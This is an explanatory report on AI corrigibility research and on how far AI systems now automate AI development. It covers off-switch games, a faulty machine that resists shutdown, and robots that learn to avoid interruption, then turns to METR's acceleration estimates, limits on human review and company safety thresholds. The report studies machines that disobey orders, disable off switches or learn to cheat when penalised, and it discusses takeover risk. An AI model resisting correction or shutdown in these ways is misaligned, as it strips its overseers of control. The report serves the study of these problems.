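
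A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would make asking more worthwhile than it is under a fixed error rate. But dangerous cases may be rare and hard to recognise, and reviewers tend to pay less attention to a system that is usually right.

The check also has to come before the action if people can't undo the damage. Luo, Bai and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's earlier software doesn't repair an object it has broken.

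### Should a robot ever disobey?

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is final once the robot has chosen to wait. A robot could instead treat the decision as evidence and combine it with its own evidence. In the first example, gains and losses are 10, $p$ is 0.95 and the person is wrong 10% of the time. If the person says stop, the chance that the action is good falls from 95% to about 68%. Going ahead is still worth 3.6 on average, so a robot designed only to get the best result for the person would ignore the instruction. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would stop.

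Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this trade-off over a series of orders. Their robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, such as its speed or cost, then picks the action that looks best. The researchers measured what it gains by thinking for itself:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{person's order})\big]$$

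If the person always orders the best action, obeying every order is optimal. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of them will do at least as well as an obedient one at each step, and better in the long run. Its potential advantage is larger when the person makes many mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants, because their orders are less informative.

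A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose a cooking robot's model includes price and speed but not allergies. When someone orders a slower and more expensive dish because the cheap one contains nuts, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and override it. In the researchers' simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, but they still did better than fully obedient ones.

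Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should at first obey every order while checking, for each order on its own, whether its own method would have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree, because a single order usually fits some set of preferences. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A trial period of ten orders reduced the harm from missing features, and did no harm later when the model was complete.

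These experiments simulated people whose preferences were simple sums of features. Real preferences are harder to model, which strengthens the researchers' advice that robots should lean towards obedience for now.

### What if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things?

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The off-switch game seems to make a machine corrigible just by making it uncertain, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can defeat this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game, in which a robot learns what people want by interacting with them.)

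In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain which value is correct, but both are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if the person orders it to shut down. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in the other cases.

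A built-in rule that forces the machine to shut down on command solves the problem in this example. The person orders the safe action and switches off any machine that disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation where the rule applies, the disaster still happens.

Rewarding a machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, even a machine that works properly will shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward only matches the expected reward for continuing, any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it. Carey would rather depend on one small shutdown module that engineers have verified than on a machine's entire model of human values being right. An off switch is for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on them.

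Supporters of the off-switch argument can reply that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, and that a trial period can catch some faulty models. Carey answers that a machine protected against some kinds of error is still incorrigible if it has other kinds. This seems right if the switch is meant to be the last line of defence. The off-switch game is better evidence that a well-designed machine need not resist correction than that a badly designed one will accept it.

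#### Better information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise another weakness, which is that the robot in their game can learn about the action's value only from the person. If a sensor could tell it the answer with a 2% error rate and the person is wrong 10% of the time, the robot would do better to disable the switch, read the sensor and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to any machine with a settled goal. It accepts that uncertainty can make override beneficial to the machine, but lists this problem and Carey's objection among the limits.

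An AI system may also get better results by bypassing a person who reasons perfectly, if it has information the person lacks. Suppose a software update helps 40% of computers and harms the rest by the same amount. A person who can't tell which group their computer is in should cancel the update. A system that can detect that the computer is in the 40% would get a better result by installing it anyway. Showing the person the evidence would remove the conflict, but only if they could understand and trust it.

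*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a rational AI system always defers to a person who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information doesn't necessarily make the system more willing to defer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) approaches the same game by ranking the machine's aims in a strict order instead of relying on uncertainty about what people want, as Overman and Bayati (2025) explain in *The Oversight Game*. If accepting shutdown ranks above finishing the task, no reward for the task can outweigh it. This removes the incentive to bypass a less informed person, but engineers would still have to build the ranking correctly, so Carey's objection applies too.

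### Learning without resisting interruption

A machine that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruption without reasoning about off switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying matters more, so in a simplified version it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

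Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though no one will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot updates its estimate $Q$ of how good each action is. Two standard methods move the estimate towards different targets:

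$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, even if a person forced the robot to do something else. It therefore values being outside at 1, and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, including forced stops, so it values being outside at 0.5, and the robot stays in. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

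Orseau and Armstrong proved these results for small, idealised environments in which the robot can reach every situation and keeps exploring. Interruptions also can't be certain from the start, or the robot would never learn what happens without them. They extended the idea to a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any environment without randomness that a computer could simulate. But they left open whether it works for methods that adjust a policy directly, so the proofs don't cover group relative policy optimization, one such method that many developers use to train language models.

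Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the reward is already correct, so the robot should learn nothing from a person's interruption. In "The Off-Switch Game", the robot doesn't know the correct reward, and the interruption is evidence about it. For example, a robot brought in from the rain should still go out on a dry day, but one stopped from crushing a box should learn to handle boxes differently. Developers need to record why a person stepped in, or the robot may learn the wrong lesson.

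### Learning when to ask

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a working system may make thousands and can't ask about them all. Overman and Bayati had a system and its overseer learn together which decisions need a check. At each step, the system either acts alone or asks, and at the same moment the overseer either trusts it or pays attention. The overseer can change or stop an action only if the system asks while they are paying attention. Both receive the same reward:

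$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{system asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{overseer checks}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the first experiment, $\lambda$ was 50 and the other two penalties were 0.1 each, so a full check adds 0.2 in penalties. If the check reliably prevents an unsafe action, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 0.4%.

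That experiment used a simulated grid with patches of lava that were absent from the system's training. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the system by picking a safe move at random. The system still learned to avoid every unsafe move and reach the goal, and it went from asking the overseer on about 50% of steps to asking on 28%. An overseer can be useful without being able to do the task, as long as it can recognise danger.

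In the second experiment, two language models with 30 billion parameters played the system and the overseer in 144 office and household scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks for guests to have access to a smart lock but doesn't say for how long. On scenarios held back from training, the system asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones.

These figures show that two models can learn to agree on which steps are risky, but they give little evidence of how well people would oversee such a system. No people took part, and the researchers set up the scenarios so that a check at a risky step always led to a safe result, whereas a real overseer would miss some problems.

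Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, if the system gains by acting alone instead of asking, the person can't lose by it. When both have the same reward, this is true by definition. They extend the result to rewards that differ slightly, but the protection weakens quickly. If each reward can depart from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the person's possible loss is limited to

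$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that is 400 times $\kappa$. A small difference between the system's values and the person's could therefore do a lot of damage over a long task without violating the guarantee.

The person also can't intervene when the system decides not to ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study voluntary deference, and it may be realistic for systems that act too fast for people to follow. But it doesn't protect against a faulty machine like Carey's, which would see no reason to ask.

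## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

At several leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the new code and run many of the experiments used to develop the next generation of models. People still decide what to work on and which results to believe. The best outside evidence suggests that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the increase. But Anthropic has withheld much of that evidence, so the public can't check it.

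### Degrees of automation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. AI agents write and run code, fix the software that experiments depend on, and carry out the experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

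Suppose a researcher wants a model to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. They could ask an AI system to write one piece of code, then check it and do the rest themselves. Or they could ask it to find out whether practising long division helps, and let it write the code, train a small model and report the result. With more autonomy, the system would come up with the idea of practising long division itself. If the whole process were automatic, the system would decide on its own that arithmetic needed work, run the research and build the result into its successor.

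AISI notes that "recursive self-improvement" often refers only to that last case, in which no human intervention is needed. Some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By that definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when people started using one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

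By the stricter definition, there is no public sign that recursive self-improvement has begun. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The paper also notes that companies don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, so such a system could exist without having been disclosed.

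### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level instruction, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figure would be inflated if they overrate AI's contribution.

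AISI's leaders cited the same measure in a letter to the British prime minister. According to Inc. Russia, they added that AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, and that the company has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

OpenAI counts how much agent work each of its researchers manages per day. The average was about half an eight-hour workday at the start of 2026 and has since risen to nearly six workdays. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company. These too are a company's figures about itself, and they measure activity, which can include a whole day an agent spends on an idea that fails.

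Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this figure to estimate how much coding agents alone increase a researcher's output. Every model he tried gave more than a twofold increase. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before and at least as concise, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

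The answer depends heavily on how coding combines with the rest of the job. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the other half went on reading, planning and interpreting results. If more of one can partly make up for less of the other, output might follow the geometric mean of the two, which gives

$$\sqrt{8 \times 1} \approx 2.8$$

But if each finding requires a fixed amount of coding and other work, and coding takes half the researcher's time, even instant coding could only double output and the amount of code needed. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that these amounts aren't fixed or that much of the new code adds little to research. A commenter on Kwa's note described something like the second possibility in product work, where easily produced code made it easier to test ideas but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

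### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better evidence than a count of code. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They examined benchmark scores, computing use, headcount and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

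In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The result was unexpected because research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, and past progress depended on ever more computing power.

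The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

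The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

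#### How much of the increase comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that is right, AI supplies about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, so the 80% is a judgment.

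Most of this help came from assisting human researchers. METR heard that fully autonomous work contributed much less, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's view by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR also said its estimate could be too high, because the index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

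#### The company's earlier estimate

Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the overall speed-up was already greater than two.

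METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's public report would be equally true of a speed-up of 1.1, so it could easily have given readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

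#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Much of the withheld evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

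McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

The worry about a roadmap is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risks METR was assessing. But secrecy also benefits a company that has competitors and was about to sell shares to the public. For now, the twofold figure is the opinion of a well-informed outside group, and other researchers can't reproduce it.

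Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts many readers' interpretation of the benchmarks. Developers now train models directly on problems with verifiable answers, so models get better at benchmarks made of such problems. He argues that this doesn't show they are getting better at the other skills they would need to improve themselves. METR limited its main claim to well-specified tasks, so his argument challenges the forecasts people have built on the measurement more than the measurement itself.

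### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

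In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and chose at random whether each task allowed AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

That trial used models from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between what people believed and what happened is more likely to still matter. When METR tried to repeat the measurement, the people who rely most on AI were reluctant to join a study that might make them work without it. METR (2026) warned in February that it was probably missing data on the most active users, which could make the measured benefit too small. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150,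 probably also discouraged people from joining.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Because opinions are unreliable and trials are getting harder to run on the people whose work has changed most, METR put a lot of weight on how fast the models were improving.

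### AI-led research compared with human-led research

AI agents do well when software can score the result. AlphaEvolve improved algorithms by testing thousands of edits. Anthropic has used agents to look for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a task that software can also score. Much research can't be scored this way, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer.

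In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, which Salvaggio discusses at length. They took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to design and run the experiments and interpret the results. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the work.

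The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents were poor at choosing which hypotheses to consider and deciding what evidence would settle the question. They also made little use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had plainly failed, when a person would probably have started again. A run on one of the papers with a different company's model went much the same way.

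Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. Still, this is a more direct comparison than any count of code, and the weaknesses it showed are in the same parts of the work that AISI says people still do. The results are also consistent with METR's, because a company can progress much faster when agents take over the engineering, even if they would make poor researchers on their own.

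### What human review costs in speed

Suppose people must do a share $h$ of a project, measured by how long it used to take, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

Suppose a project used to take people 100 hours, and an AI system works ten times as fast as a person. If people keep 10 hours of the work, the AI does the other 90 in 9, so the project takes 19 hours and is done 5.3 times as fast. If people keep 30 hours, the project takes 37 hours and is done only 2.7 times as fast.

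Making the AI faster soon stops helping much. At 100 times human speed, the second project still takes nearly 31 hours, because 30 of them are human work. Reducing that human work to 10 hours would save far more time than making the AI ten times faster. A company in a race will feel pressure to reduce human time at every step that still needs a person.

Checking is also new work, which the formula leaves out. If each hour of delegated work needs $r$ hours of human review, the speed-up becomes

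$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)\left(\dfrac{1}{s} + r\right)}$$

With $h = 0.1$, $s = 10$ and 12 minutes of review for each delegated hour ($r = 0.2$), the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 2.7. This fairly quick check adds as much time as tripling the share of the work that people do themselves.

A researcher can save some of this by supervising several agents at once instead of waiting for each one to finish. In the same example, each project takes 28 hours of human time, so one person could complete about 3.6 projects in the time one project used to take. At that point human attention is the only limit, and adding more agents would only lengthen the queue of work waiting for the researcher.

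OpenAI's figures suggest that each hour of agent work may already get little of that attention. A researcher whose agents do half a workday of work per day could in principle spend two hours checking each hour of it. If the agents do nearly six workdays of work, a researcher who did nothing but check it would have about 10 minutes for each hour, too little for even the 12-minute check in the example. In practice, researchers must be checking only some of the work, checking the results but not how the agents reached them, or using other AI systems to help.

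Reviewing some work only lightly doesn't have to be reckless. A program that passes good tests may need only a quick look, while a surprising experimental result deserves several hours of checking. Reviewers can concentrate on the steps where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. But they have to know which steps those are, which can be difficult because an error in the code that measures a model's safety may look like any other line of code.

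Reviewers may also lose skill. People who no longer write training code get less practice at spotting errors in it, and those who join the field now may never get that practice. If review then took longer, a company would see the delay. But if review took the same time and caught fewer errors, the speed-up would look unchanged. None of the measurements from Anthropic or OpenAI described here would show the missed errors, because they count how much work the agents do and how well the models score.

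### Could the process run away?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey of 25 AI experts, 23 of whom said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

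Whether it would do so depends on whether research speeds up by more than the work grows. Suppose each generation of AI makes research $a$ times faster, but the next generation takes $w$ times as much research to produce. Each generation then takes $w/a$ times as long to produce as the one before. For example, suppose the first generation takes 12 months and research speed doubles each time. If the work grows by half each time, the next three generations take 9, about 7 and about 5 months. If the work triples each time, they take 18, 27 and about 40 months, and progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

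When $w$ is smaller than $a$, the total time for all later generations is finite:

$$12\left(1 + \frac{w}{a} + \frac{w^2}{a^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{12}{1 - w/a}$$

With a ratio of 0.75, an endless series of generations would take 48 months in total. No physical process can complete endless generations in a finite time, so the ratio would have to change at some point. It takes time to run experiments and build data centres, for example. It makes an enormous difference whether the ratio changes after one more generation or after ten, but we can't work that out from the formula.

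METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of a major one in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. AISI is more cautious about timing in its letter. It says progress could slow because of shortages of computing power and new training data, and because AI systems have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

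thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require AI to take over the remaining work as quickly as it took over the first quarter, and the remaining work includes the judgments at which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, so a closed loop of them may run short of variety. Self-questioning systems have had this trouble on a small scale when their question-writers kept reusing one template.

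People's share of the work also limits how much AI can speed up research. If that share stays at 30%, research can't become more than about 3.3 times as fast as it was without AI, however much AI improves. For research to keep speeding up without limit, people's share would have to keep shrinking towards zero, so companies would have to keep handing decisions to AI or lose control of those decisions.

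The danger begins before that point. AISI warns in its letter that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and errors that those systems miss could affect later generations of models. Sarma and colleagues are also concerned about deliberate interference. Research agents have the same access to a company's code, data and models as trusted employees do, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly change the systems it helps to build.

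## Who decides how much autonomy to allow, and by what rules?

For now, the companies that build the most capable models decide how much of their research to hand over to AI. Laws in Europe and some American states require them to assess and disclose certain risks, but don't set a minimum share of the work that people must do. The companies have written thresholds for automated research into their own policies, which they can change.

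### The case for automating quickly

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) quotes the company's prediction that automated research will produce models that "directly enhance human welfare". Research agents can also work on safety. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that every leading company relies on AI to monitor other AI systems, strengthen its security and study how models work. A company that gave up these tools might find it harder to make its models safe.

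Anthropic also has commercial reasons to let AI do more of the development work. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reads the company's October share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as a plan to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on purchases and leases in the year to September 2027, more than twice its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A slowdown that hurt sales would make those bills hard to pay.

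Piper objects that the plan itself reduces human oversight. The companies want to run far more research agents than people could watch, so people will end up reading AI-written reports on AI-run experiments. She cites OpenAI's figure that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. She also quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

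Her title claims more than this evidence supports, since neither company has announced that it will give up the power to stop a run. But she is right about attention. By OpenAI's figures, a researcher already has only minutes to check each hour of agent work. People without whom the work once couldn't proceed must increasingly notice for themselves when to step in.

### Keeping people as research partners

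In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose that developers instead build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing the problem to interpreting the results. They call this "co-improvement" and argue that it would be safer and faster than building systems that improve themselves alone.

Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI systems should find the next large advance in AI sooner by working together, because they are currently good at different parts of the research. Past advances, such as combining a huge labelled image collection with a new kind of network, took researchers years of failed attempts. Coding ability improved a lot once developers aimed for it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same of research collaboration if developers build tests for it and train on them.

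People who take part at every stage of a project have more chances to notice that it is heading toward a harmful outcome. A system left to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that ignores what people need.

The paper reports no experiment, so the claim about speed is a prediction. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering but chose hypotheses badly, which supports the prediction for now. The prediction looks weaker over a longer period, because Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, adding a person to an AI system that already outperformed people tended to make the results worse. If that happened in research, a company would have to choose between keeping the partnership and working faster.

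Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They hope co-improvement will let people understand and influence more before then.

### Slowing down until the checks catch up

In June 2026, Anthropic called on AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. The news agency ANI reported that his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreement across the industry on pace, and cooperation between countries.

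Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The rest depends on other companies. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. Observer reports that Anthropic released two new versions of its leading model on 9 November, the day before it set a price range for its shares.

A company might sincerely want a slowdown and still not start one. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a result worth 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, a company gets 1 more by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, provided that someone could detect the racing. Detection is one reason to put evaluators inside companies,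 even if they have no power to stop anything.

Paul Christiano thinks slowing AI development is already urgent. He helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself in three public lectures in November 2026. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the Hugging Face break-in followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can.

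Christiano says that no model or set of past cases supports this number. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could accept much of his evidence and still object that people would die during a delay whom better medicine might have saved. But his case for acting now doesn't depend on the exact figure. He wants a slowdown now, while companies and governments build the security, rules and risk management they'd need to stop later, when stopping will matter more. His argument is persuasive if these safeguards take years to build and the warning comes late.

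### Weak and strong recursion

Ball objects to treating all use of AI in AI research as a step towards disaster. He uses "weak recursion" to describe a technology being an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make better iron or railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which he believes has never happened.

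Ball reads METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled as evidence of the weak kind. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He also argues that METR ruled out only growth in training compute as the cause, while companies have vastly increased the compute their research agents run on. On this view, the amount of money the companies can raise limits the acceleration.

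He argues that banning AI from AI research would mean giving up economic growth, new medicines and an advantage over rival countries. He adds that the same ability often brings both the danger and the benefit. For example, the security holes an AI system finds in software were already there, and a hostile government may already know about them.

Ball still wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI companies. He supports evaluators inside companies, audits, strong security and public reports of worrying incidents, so he and Amodei agree on more than their different conclusions about pace suggest.

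His distinction is hard to apply because a company could move from one kind of recursion to the other without any single step looking important. If AI leads 26% of the research one month and 30% the next, both months look like weak recursion, and so might the month in which people stop understanding the results. People could also face the danger AISI described, more code than they can check, while still setting every goal. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which arrangements of people and AI call for stronger safeguards, which is probably a more useful question for a regulator than whether recursion has begun.

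### What the companies' thresholds trigger

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger precautions. The abilities they cover include automated AI research, as well as help in making biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

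#### Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on a Gizmodo report, this means double the baseline pace, and the company can act whether it has observed the doubling or only expects it.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold within days. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, told investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) adds that Anthropic based this forecast on internal estimates and its expectations for its next models, and had not found any existing model that met the threshold. According to Playtech, Anthropic treated the threshold as reached in the 10 November version.

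Mowshowitz records that METR's Ajeya Cotra had come to a similar view from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's pace was about 1.7 times its earlier pace, counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. That is short of a doubling, but a different baseline period could put the figure above 2. Because an expected doubling also counts, Anthropic didn't have to settle whether its pace had already doubled before it acted.

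Crossing the threshold doesn't stop development. Playtech says Anthropic now has to consider wider monitoring of what the models do, stronger protection of the company's computers and more testing for weaknesses. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the policy's earlier pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

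According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also admitted in the November filing that it had sometimes been late to notice a large acceleration, and might be again. Such delays seriously weaken any rule that takes effect when the company notices something. Anthropic added that it didn't expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It said it was considering a policy change to keep people in control, but it had not yet committed to one.

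A small group has the power to change that policy. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

#### OpenAI

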